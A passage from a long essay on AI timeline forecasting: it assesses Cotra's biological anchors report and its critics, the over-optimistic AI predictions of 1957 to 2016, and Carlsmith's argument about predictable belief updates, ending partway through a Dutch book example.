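| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra gave reasons for each weight, but wrote that the choice was "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". As a rough check, she noted that her framework implied the models of 2020 should be much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her. This check also relies on intuition, because nobody has a scale for comparing a language model with a bee.

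### From computation to a date

To work out when developers could afford this much computation, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI summarises in a guide to the report. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

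Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year. That rate is the product of three yearly factors: 1.32 from cheaper computation, 1.41 from higher spending and between 1.26 and 1.41 from better algorithms. Cotra expected faster growth between 2020 and 2025, while companies raised their spending to what they could already afford.

When she combined all this with the weighted anchors, the model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

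A simplified version of the calculation shows how strongly the date depends on the growth rate. Suppose a transformative model needs a trillion (10¹²) times as much effective compute as GPT-3, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Years to close the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
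|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x a year | The forecast, according to Scott Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7x a year | The outcome, according to Scott Alexander | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander, a blogger who first reviewed the report in 2022, returned to it in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. For the outcome, he gives Epoch AI's estimate, from data for 2020 to 2025, that developers could train a model with 10.7 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. This does not mean that models became 10.7 times more capable.

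His forecast figure is less certain, because he also gives 3.6x as the measured growth in physical computing power alone, before any gain from algorithms, and may have mixed up the two numbers. Cotra's own assumptions are clearer for the years after 2025, but the record for those years is still too short to test them. Either way, effective compute has grown much faster than she expected.

### Why the forecast of algorithmic progress was too low

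Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. He finds she was fairly close on spending and on the price of computation, though she left out the growing length of training runs. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. On his figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

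Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and measured how much computation later systems needed to match it. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative models. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on image recognition, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure whether a new algorithm reduced the computation required.

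Both steps made the forecast too low. Going from the measured threefold improvement to 68% accounts for about two-thirds of the error in the algorithm forecast, and going from 68% to 30% for the rest. Alexander attributes the larger part to the fact that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the simple improvements already made. Later research found that measured progress could be ten times faster on hard tasks, and training the most advanced AI is a hard task.

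Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the measured rate. Readers could have tried a faster rate, although she gave no number for how wrong the estimate might be.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the report on explosive growth, extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI speeding up its own development. According to Alexander, this moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data and the plans of AI companies. He reran the model with the new numbers, and it gave a date of 2030.

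Crox's result shows that changing the inputs alone could move the date by 13 years, but not that 2030 is right. Alexander says it "matches the current vibes", but those are other people's forecasts, and they vary more than he suggests. He puts the current range at the late 2020s to the 2040s, whereas the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey chose 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives this century.

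The recent growth rate may not last either. If physical computing power grew 3.6-fold every year, the largest training run would use nearly five million times as much after twelve years. Cotra's limits on spending and prices were guesses, but some limit must exist. If AGI turns out to need much more compute than Crox's inputs imply, growth could slow before developers reach that amount.

### Whether the brain constrains the date

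In December 2021, more than a year after Cotra posted the report, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected its whole method. His main objection was that people would build AI by different means from those that produced the brain, so we could not use the brain's computation to estimate how much a machine would need. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, but nobody could have predicted this by tracking a steady improvement in efficiency.

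Cotra had already offered an answer in the report, arguing that human designs tend to fall short of natural ones by a roughly predictable amount. In a brief comparison for her, the AI researcher Paul Christiano found that human-made devices typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. These ranges are wide and the evidence is thin. Even a commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who thinks the method is the best available calls this support "very small and fragile". The commenter suggests comparing more devices and checking whether the gap was similar in 1950.

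This weakness matters less the faster effective compute grows. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would take 33 years to cover that range at 2.5x a year, so choosing the wrong anchor could ruin the forecast, but it would take less than 13 years at 10.7x a year. Yudkowsky's objection was therefore strong against the model as Cotra published it, but would have been weaker against a version with the right growth rate.

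Alexander judges that the disruptive new methods Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared by early 2026. AI had improved mostly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Alexander accepts that progress sped up around 2024, when companies began letting models use more computation while answering a question (test-time compute), but he considers the change too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant.

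In a reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong, one user argues that test-time compute is that kind of shift. Each earlier generation of GPT models used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. If models kept improving quickly anyway, some of the improvement came from something other than training compute, the quantity Cotra was tracking. Another user objected that test-time compute, after providing roughly two years of progress almost for free, soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

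Cotra had partly anticipated test-time compute. In her 2020 discussion of horizon length, she suggested that developers might train models to carry out short steps of reasoning and chain many of them together to make a complex decision, which was one of her reasons for thinking that a short horizon might be enough. Her framework therefore had some room for new methods, but test-time compute changed how developers turn computation into ability, and her growth forecast had no term for it.

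The short-horizon anchor may also have held up better than Alexander thinks. He considers it ruled out because models in METR's tests can already do tasks that take people hours, and they still aren't AGI. But METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon describes how much experience each training example requires. Models trained largely to predict the next word can now do work that takes people hours, which is some evidence that models can learn long tasks from short examples. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies now also train models on longer problems.

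Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then. He therefore expected AGI sooner than Cotra's median, whether or not her assumptions about current methods were right. Alexander credits him with this, and forecasts have moved toward earlier dates. But the date is still uncertain, and the argument gives no reason to choose 2030 over 2045.

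### Whether the report was meant to give a date

Supporters of the report reply that its critics misread its purpose. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's objections concern assumptions the report doesn't make about how people will build transformative AI. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the year it becomes affordable could serve as a loose upper limit, since cheaper methods might arrive sooner.

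An early arrival would count against the report's probabilities, which gave transformative AI only about an 8% chance before 2030 and 10% by 2031, but it would not refute an upper limit. Cotra thought the model overestimated the chance of an early date, because regulation or some other obstacle could cause delays. If AGI arrives around 2030, the lower end of her distribution will have been the most misleading part.

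The commenter who defends the method under *Contradict my take* says the date was late because the report also left out how AI systems would speed up AI research before they became transformative. Davidson's model includes this effect. But Alexander points out that the effect had barely begun by early 2026, so it can't explain why algorithms improved so much faster than Cotra expected between 2020 and 2025. It may matter more for the rest of the decade.

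### How much depended on one or two guesses

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate calculation mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long decline in the price of computation, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually have enough for any of the anchors, including evolution. He added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on one paper about image recognition, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model.

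The aside turned out to be the better criticism, because chip prices fell roughly as Cotra expected but algorithmic progress did not match her forecast. The critic was right more generally that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers, though he emphasized the wrong one.

A forecaster can check for this by changing one input at a time. On Alexander's figures, Cotra expected physical computing power to grow about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years to close if algorithms improve by 30% a year, and 13 years if they improve by 200%. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made a related criticism in an early review. He thought the model was too confident because Cotra used single values for key rates such as algorithmic progress, instead of a range that could change over time. A range wide enough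 to include the true rate would have given more probability to the 2030s.

Using six anchors protected the forecast from error less than it might seem. Alexander found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. He suggests that this may be the method working as intended, or may just have been luck. The LessWrong reply is harsher, arguing that averaging reduces error only when each estimate has some connection to the truth, and that there is no reason computation inside nematodes should tell us anything about how much computation it takes to train AI.

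Five of the six anchors, which together carry 80% of the weight, also use the same figure for the brain's computing power, so if that figure is wrong, all five are wrong in the same direction. In the neural-network anchors, a higher figure also means more parameters and therefore more training examples, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate becomes a nearly hundredfold error in the computation needed.

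### Whether intuition or the model came first

Because so many inputs were matters of judgment, someone who already had a date in mind could have chosen inputs to match it. Yudkowsky has long suspected Open Philanthropy of something similar. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he says that it arrived at its long timelines by invalid reasoning and then let those timelines control its funding, and he invites readers to correct him.

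In the discussion that followed, a forecaster, who sees his own work as building on Cotra's, recalled going through her spreadsheet soon after it appeared. He had changed each parameter to the value he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same model could give either 2030 or 2050, he should admit that he had started with an intuition and then looked for parameters to fit it.

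The forecaster disagreed. He recalled that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he said it was hard to attribute the change exactly. He accepted that people often fit models to their intuitions and did not object to using a model partly for that purpose. A model can help someone express an intuition precisely and sometimes change it.

The spreadsheet alone can't settle the argument. Two people who get dates 20 years apart from the same formula must have used different inputs, but each may have chosen them honestly, one at a time. He was also recalling, several years later, what caused his own belief, and people are not good at identifying such causes. Better evidence would be a written record of the date he expected before opening the spreadsheet, along with his reasons for each input.

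The model clearly influenced some readers' forecasts. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* calls it the biggest input into its author's timelines apart from trust in other people. The model's influence on Cotra's own forecast is less clear. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that the 2020 results were close to her overall view at the time, and that other approaches to the question did little to change it. She also says her personal probabilities "bounced around quite a lot". The agreement between the results and her view could mean that the model set her view, that her view guided her choice of inputs, or some of each.

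In that 2022 update she moved her median to about 2040, attributing the change mainly to further thinking and discussion. A forecaster can reasonably change her mind without much new data if she notices a consideration she had missed. But in that case events since 2020 support the ten-year change less than they might appear to, and readers have to judge the arguments themselves.

*Updating my AI timelines*, a post from December 2022, describes how its author came to trust a model over his intuition. He had publicly offered bets against people with short timelines. He then built his own model of when transformative AI would arrive, which gave a median of 2037. His intuition suggested a much later date, but he decided the model was more reliable, even though he wasn't very confident in it.

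He had learned this partly from an earlier mistake. Another of his forecasting models had implied human-level language models by 2030, but he hadn't believed it because he thought language models would struggle to reason reliably through many steps. Using ChatGPT convinced him that this was less of an obstacle than he had assumed. He had underestimated GPT-3 because he was bad at writing prompts for it, and he didn't think ChatGPT was a major advance on earlier models.

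His final median was 2047, ten years later than the model's, because he allowed for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole approach was wrong. He defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or has a comparably large effect, and he expected dangerous and highly capable systems well before that. If the approach was right and there were no delays or catastrophes, he would have bet weakly on a date before 2039.

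Another reason he gave for the change was that almost everyone else seemed to be moving towards shorter timelines. He tried to allow for a bandwagon effect and still thought he should move substantially. Other people's updates are useful evidence if they know something he doesn't. But many of them had also just tried ChatGPT, and to the extent that they were reacting to the same experience, he was counting it twice.

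## Early successes that raised expectations too far, 1957 to 2016

After trying ChatGPT, that forecaster realized he had expected too little of language models. In the first decades of AI, several people who had just watched a new program succeed expected too much of the field.

### The ten-year predictions of 1957

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell of the Rand Corporation at the banquet of an operations research society in Pittsburgh. In the lecture, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

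Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints much of Simon and Newell's reasoning. They called a problem well-structured if someone could state it in numbers and solve it by a known method. Most executive decisions, such as how to word a sick-leave policy, are ill-structured. Simon and Newell thought they had begun to understand how people solve such problems using heuristics, or rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. They saw no obvious limit to what a computer could do if it could use heuristics too.

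Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw. The philosopher Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of mathematical logic. They could also point to programs that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, played a fair game of checkers, and designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. Simon warned his audience that such examples were "still very few".

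In 1956, a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner at chess on a reduced board. In 1958, Simon, Newell and Shaw described their own chess program, which they had not fully debugged, and wrote that the predicted theorem and music would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. In October 1960, their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

| Prediction for 1967 | State of the field by 1965 | What happened later |
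|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | No program played even good amateur chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Programs had proved theorems that people already knew | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s, but a person had proposed it |
| Critics value a computer's music | The ILLIAC computer had composed in the style of Palestrina | Nobody agreed on a test, so there is no clear date |
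| Most psychological theories are programs or statements about them | A few were | Psychologists adopted the language of information processing, but most theories did not become programs |

The second prediction shows how easily enthusiasm could lead people to overstate a result. W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and Dreyfus found that Pappus had published the same proof in about 300 CE.

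Chess took 40 years instead of ten largely because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead one move for each player means checking 30 × 30 = 900 positions. Looking ahead two moves each means checking 810,000, and four moves each means checking more than 600 billion. A program that checks every position must run 900 times faster to search one move further in the same time. It can save time by skipping moves that look unpromising, but one of those may be the winning move. Watching a program beat a beginner gave forecasters little idea of how much work remained.

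In 1962 Newell wrote that most of the problems in organising such programs were still unsolved to some extent. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) says that after the first burst of programs he focused increasingly on the limitations that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind. He was still working on those limitations 30 years later.

### Simon's claim about "any work"

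Simon is even better known for predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People often date the prediction to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960 and quotes the surrounding passage.

Simon asked which jobs people would still have in 1980. He relied on the economic principle of comparative advantage, which implies that people keep the work where machines have the smallest lead, even if machines could do every job. He expected people to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground, solving some kinds of unstructured problems, and providing face-to-face services.

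Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. In context, Simon's forecast about employment is more moderate than the famous sentence suggests. The sentence itself is harder to defend, because machines in 1980 were not technically capable of doing most human work, regardless of the economics.

### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

In a 1965 report, Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had early, dramatic success and then met unexpected difficulty. Pattern recognition, which he also examined, had been hard from the start.

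By 1954 machine translation researchers had built a mechanical dictionary that converted a text word by word, and many of them thought a working system was close. Five US government agencies then spent about $16 million on the problem over ten years, and the main result was a better understanding of how complicated language is. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. One of these was how to choose the right meaning of a word from its context.

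Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for assuming that early progress toward a goal can be continued until the goal is reached. Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal, and Dreyfus replied that on this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward reaching the moon. Climbing does bring the man closer to the moon, but he can't reach it that way.

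Dreyfus also explained why he thought the programs' early successes would not extend to harder problems. He examined a transcript, published by Simon, of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended, and only then works through particular moves. Players consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so this player can't have found the rook by checking every piece and every reply. Dreyfus concluded that people first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, then "count out" the possibilities there. Programs could only count out, which was enough for checkers, but he thought it was not enough for chess.

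He had a similar objection to the Logic Theorist. A program by Hao Wang proved all 52 of the theorems the Logic Theorist had attempted, in less than five minutes and without heuristics. If a machine could prove them by routine calculation, the Logic Theorist's partial success was weak evidence that its authors had discovered how people solve problems.

### How well Dreyfus's argument held up

Dreyfus was right about the dates, since none of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. But he also thought that digital computers could play chess and go only to a small extent, and that translating ordinary language and recognizing varied and distorted patterns were completely beyond them. Computers now do all of these things, and they beat the best human players at chess and go.

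Deep Blue won mainly by calculation, examining up to 200 million chess positions a second. Dreyfus had admitted that a machine could in principle calculate everything in chess, and had objected only that this was impractical. But he underestimated how far calculation could go in practice.

Go supports his argument better. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. The networks picked out promising moves, which the program then searched through. That is close to his description of zeroing in and counting out. Machine translation and image recognition also improved greatly once researchers trained neural networks on examples instead of writing rules.

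Dreyfus had approvingly quoted a 1961 suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that these tasks might need a computer whose parts don't each have a simple, describable function. A neural network fits that description fairly well. But Dreyfus expected progress to require computers "of an entirely different sort", and neural networks run on digital chips. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus was right about translation and images, though wrong about chess. Muehlhauser judges his criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

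Dreyfus also overreached in other ways. Papert (1968) ridiculed him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

The tree argument is hard for forecasters to apply because someone climbing a ladder that reaches the goal and someone climbing a tree that doesn't both see steady progress. Dreyfus suggested looking for diminishing returns and asking whether the solved problems were only the easy ones. This test would have worked well in 1965, but stagnation can mislead people too. Research funding for neural networks fell almost to nothing after a 1969 book proved that simple versions had severe limits, yet neural networks later did much of what Dreyfus had thought impossible. His comparison of AI with alchemy is consistent with this, since people did eventually turn lead into gold using nuclear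 physics, and nobody could have estimated the date from the alchemists' results.

### Why difficult tasks came before easy ones

Some of the early optimism came from a belief that the principles behind great chess would turn out to be the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that attributes this belief to the first AI researchers. Few people excel at chess or mathematics, whereas almost everyone can cross a room or recognise a friend. It therefore seemed that a machine that could play chess well or do mathematics would soon manage these everyday tasks too.

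In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that we don't notice any effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and consciously, so it feels hard even when it requires little computation.

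Some pioneers had seen this early. Simon's list of jobs that people would keep included work on rough ground. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby but only a million of those years "were spent in human form". Although he knew which part was hard, he still guessed that machines would be doing the most difficult science by 1978.

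The paradox describes only a tendency. Recognising objects in photographs was one of the tasks that people do easily and computers did badly, but by 2015 it had become one of AI's greatest successes. The next prominent forecaster to expect too much was therefore starting from a task that machines had learned to do.

### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

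Hinton had good reason to be impressed. In 2012 he and two of his students entered a program called AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest that gave programs five guesses at what each photograph showed. AlexNet missed the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next best entry. By 2015 the best system missed about 3.6%, and a researcher who tried the task himself missed about 5%. Reading a medical scan looked like a similar task. In 2017 a Stanford group reported that its program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists.

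Employment of radiologists rose instead. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. According to a 2025 article by Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*, US residency programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 training positions that year, and average pay was about 48% higher than in 2015. Following Hinton's advice would have worsened the shortage of radiologists.

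One reason is that reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on other work, such as advising doctors, supervising scans and teaching. By the weak-link formula from the growth models, if AI read every image instantly and people still did everything else, a radiologist could handle at most 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.6 times as many cases. Hospitals could absorb an increase of that size if faster reading led doctors to order more scans.

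Another reason is that a good test result doesn't guarantee reliable work in practice. A program that detects pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital may do worse on those from another hospital's machines, and it may be unable to detect a tumour in the same image. A radiologist has to deal with whatever the image shows, including rare conditions with few training examples, and somebody has to be legally responsible for the report. The chess programs and the mechanical dictionary had also worked on a narrow selection of cases, and their builders had expected them to go on to handle the rest.

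Hinton told the *Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That defence is reasonable for reading scans, where AI has continued to improve. It doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on AI being able to do the whole job by a certain date.

### What collections of past predictions show

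Famous failed predictions are a poor sample because people remember them for having failed. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to be more systematic by using a database of 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human ability, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of those to a single year.

The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by 50 years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and that both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. They had expected poor performance because forecasters of AI get almost no feedback. They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own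 lives, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained judgment or a non-expert's reliance on such a judgment. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures.

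| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups did differ, although some were very small. People working on AGI expected it soonest. They may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose that work. We can't tell from the figures which group is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

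The similarity between failed predictions and all predictions is also misleading. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why with an example. Suppose that in every decade equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. The ten-year predictions fail first, so short predictions are always overrepresented among the known failures, even though forecasters' habits haven't changed. If the failures instead look like the whole collection, early and recent forecasters probably had different habits, so we can't assume that recent forecasts share the faults of the old ones.

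The fact that people keep saying "twenty years" doesn't prove much either. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already arrived, will always have a median forecast of 20 years, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. They could rationally repeat that forecast for decades, although the long wait should eventually make them doubt the 3.4%.

### How far bold claims distort the record

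People choose whether to make public predictions, and those who expect AI soon have a more exciting story to tell. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the same database that omits duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. Its compilers compared these predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave median dates roughly a decade later, but the comparison is rough, and about half of the surveys showed no clear difference.

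The gap seems to have been larger in the early years. All six predictions in the dataset from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, but not everyone in the field shared Simon and Good's optimism. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, only 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years. Another 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

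Some bold claims may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and that the article contained obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky was still optimistic in his own writing, and in 1967 he was convinced that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

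Muehlhauser concludes that excessive hope about human-level AI was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later accounts often exaggerate it. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. One saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by helping configure orders. By then many older researchers were warning their colleagues against overclaiming, and in 1984 some introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. Forecasters who learn only to distrust optimism can make the opposite error and underestimate progress, as recent expert panels have done.

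Muehlhauser also asked what he would have believed at the time. He could have consulted sceptics, including Shannon and John Pierce of Bell Labs, who told a 1961 panel that he was "not at all converted" by an optimistic argument from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Muehlhauser guesses that with less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their hopes. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't be sure, because he read all of them knowing how the next 50 years turned out.

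## Meeting GPT-4: Carlsmith on gut feeling and predictable changes of mind

Muehlhauser tried to guess what he would have believed in the 1960s if he had studied AI for longer. People can similarly ask whether they would change their minds if they could try the AI systems of 2030 today. If they already know that they would, they have no obvious reason to wait until 2030 to do so.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, posted *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) about two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had noticed that when a better model came out, people tried it, and many who hadn't been worried about AI became much more worried. That makes sense for someone who didn't expect AI to improve so quickly, but Carlsmith's own worry grew even though he had expected it.

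Carlsmith estimates the chance of "doom", his shorthand for an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals people didn't intend. This is different from forecasting AI capabilities, since someone could expect AGI within five years and still think it will probably be safe. Trying a new model gives direct evidence about what AI can do, but only indirect evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The rules of probability in the essay still apply to forecasts of both capability and risk.

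### A surprise he had already predicted

Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013 and came to think the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but the risk didn't feel real. He could picture the flames and poisoned ash of a nuclear war, but hardly anything when he thought about AI. At the time, he treated his lack of fear as evidence that perhaps he should be more sceptical of the argument.

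Language models made Carlsmith trust his gut less. He knew about scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and training data, and he had no particular reason to think the improvement would stop. Yet he wrote that when he used one of the newest models, "some part of me was still surprised". Looking back, he found some silly gaps in what his gut had expected. For instance, he had never really imagined that people could talk to a smart AI and have it understand them, although he had used Siri and only needed to picture a better version.

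A paper from April 2023 had a similar effect on Carlsmith. It described 25 AI characters in a simulated town resembling the video game *The Sims*, who spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party and asked one another out. Reading it, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he'd see something like this, so it shouldn't have changed his mind much.

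Carlsmith calls catching this kind of mistake "noticing your non-confusion." When people are confused by something they see, they have usually got something wrong about the world. In these cases, Carlsmith's explicit beliefs were fine and he was surprised only at a gut level, which suggests that his gut feelings had not reflected information he already had.

Carlsmith's comparison with death helps explain why he no longer reads much into feeling calm. Everybody knows they will die, but many people only feel it when a doctor shows them the scans. If people barely react emotionally to something certain until it is close, their calm about a distant danger is little evidence of whether the danger is real.

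### Why the direction of an update can be predictable

Carlsmith checks his changes of mind against a rule for Bayesians, people who change their credences as probability theory requires. Suppose someone has credence p in a claim today and expects to receive some evidence. With probability q₁ it will leave them at credence c₁, with probability q₂ at c₂, and so on. Then

p = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + …

In words, today's credence must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. If it were lower than that, the person should raise it now.

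A rational person can sometimes predict whether their credence will go up or down. Carlsmith illustrates this with an election. Suppose you are 99% sure that Donald Trump has won, and you are about to open a newspaper that will tell you. You should be 99% sure that your credence is about to rise to 100%. But you shouldn't raise it in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to 0%. Your expected credence after reading the newspaper is 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%, the same as your credence now.

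The same thing happens with weaker evidence. Suppose you give a candidate a 90% chance of winning and are about to watch a debate. You might think there is an 80% chance that the candidate does well, which would raise your estimate to 95%, and a 20% chance that the candidate does badly, which would lower it to 70%. Weighted by their probabilities, those estimates average to 90%, but a small rise is still the most likely outcome.

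Carlsmith thinks people should generally expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely should therefore usually expect to become less worried as evidence comes in. If they keep getting more worried, their estimate may be too low. There are exceptions, including one that is important for AI.

### The GPT-6 example

Carlsmith illustrates the gut's mistake with GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future model. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", whatever that means to you. If it is, you will think doom is 50% likely, and if it isn't, 10%. Your credence in doom today should be

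0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is a long way off when you answer, and your gut takes no part in the exercise. You reason that a scary-smart GPT-6 would be somewhat bad news, so you put doom at 20% in that case and 10% otherwise:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

Then GPT-6 arrives, it is as smart as you expected, and you find yourself at 50%.

A bookmaker who predicted this change of mind could take your money with a Dutch book, a set of bets that you accept as fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives a general method for constructing one, which works with Carlsmith's numbers. The bets involve a ticket that pays $100 if doom happens, assuming the holder could collect.

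1. Today you sell the ticket for $20, on the condition that the sale is cancelled if GPT-6 isn't scary smart. At 20%, that is a fair price.
2. You also accept a side bet. You win $6 if GPT-6 is scary smart and lose $24 if it isn't. At odds of 80 to 20, this is fair too.
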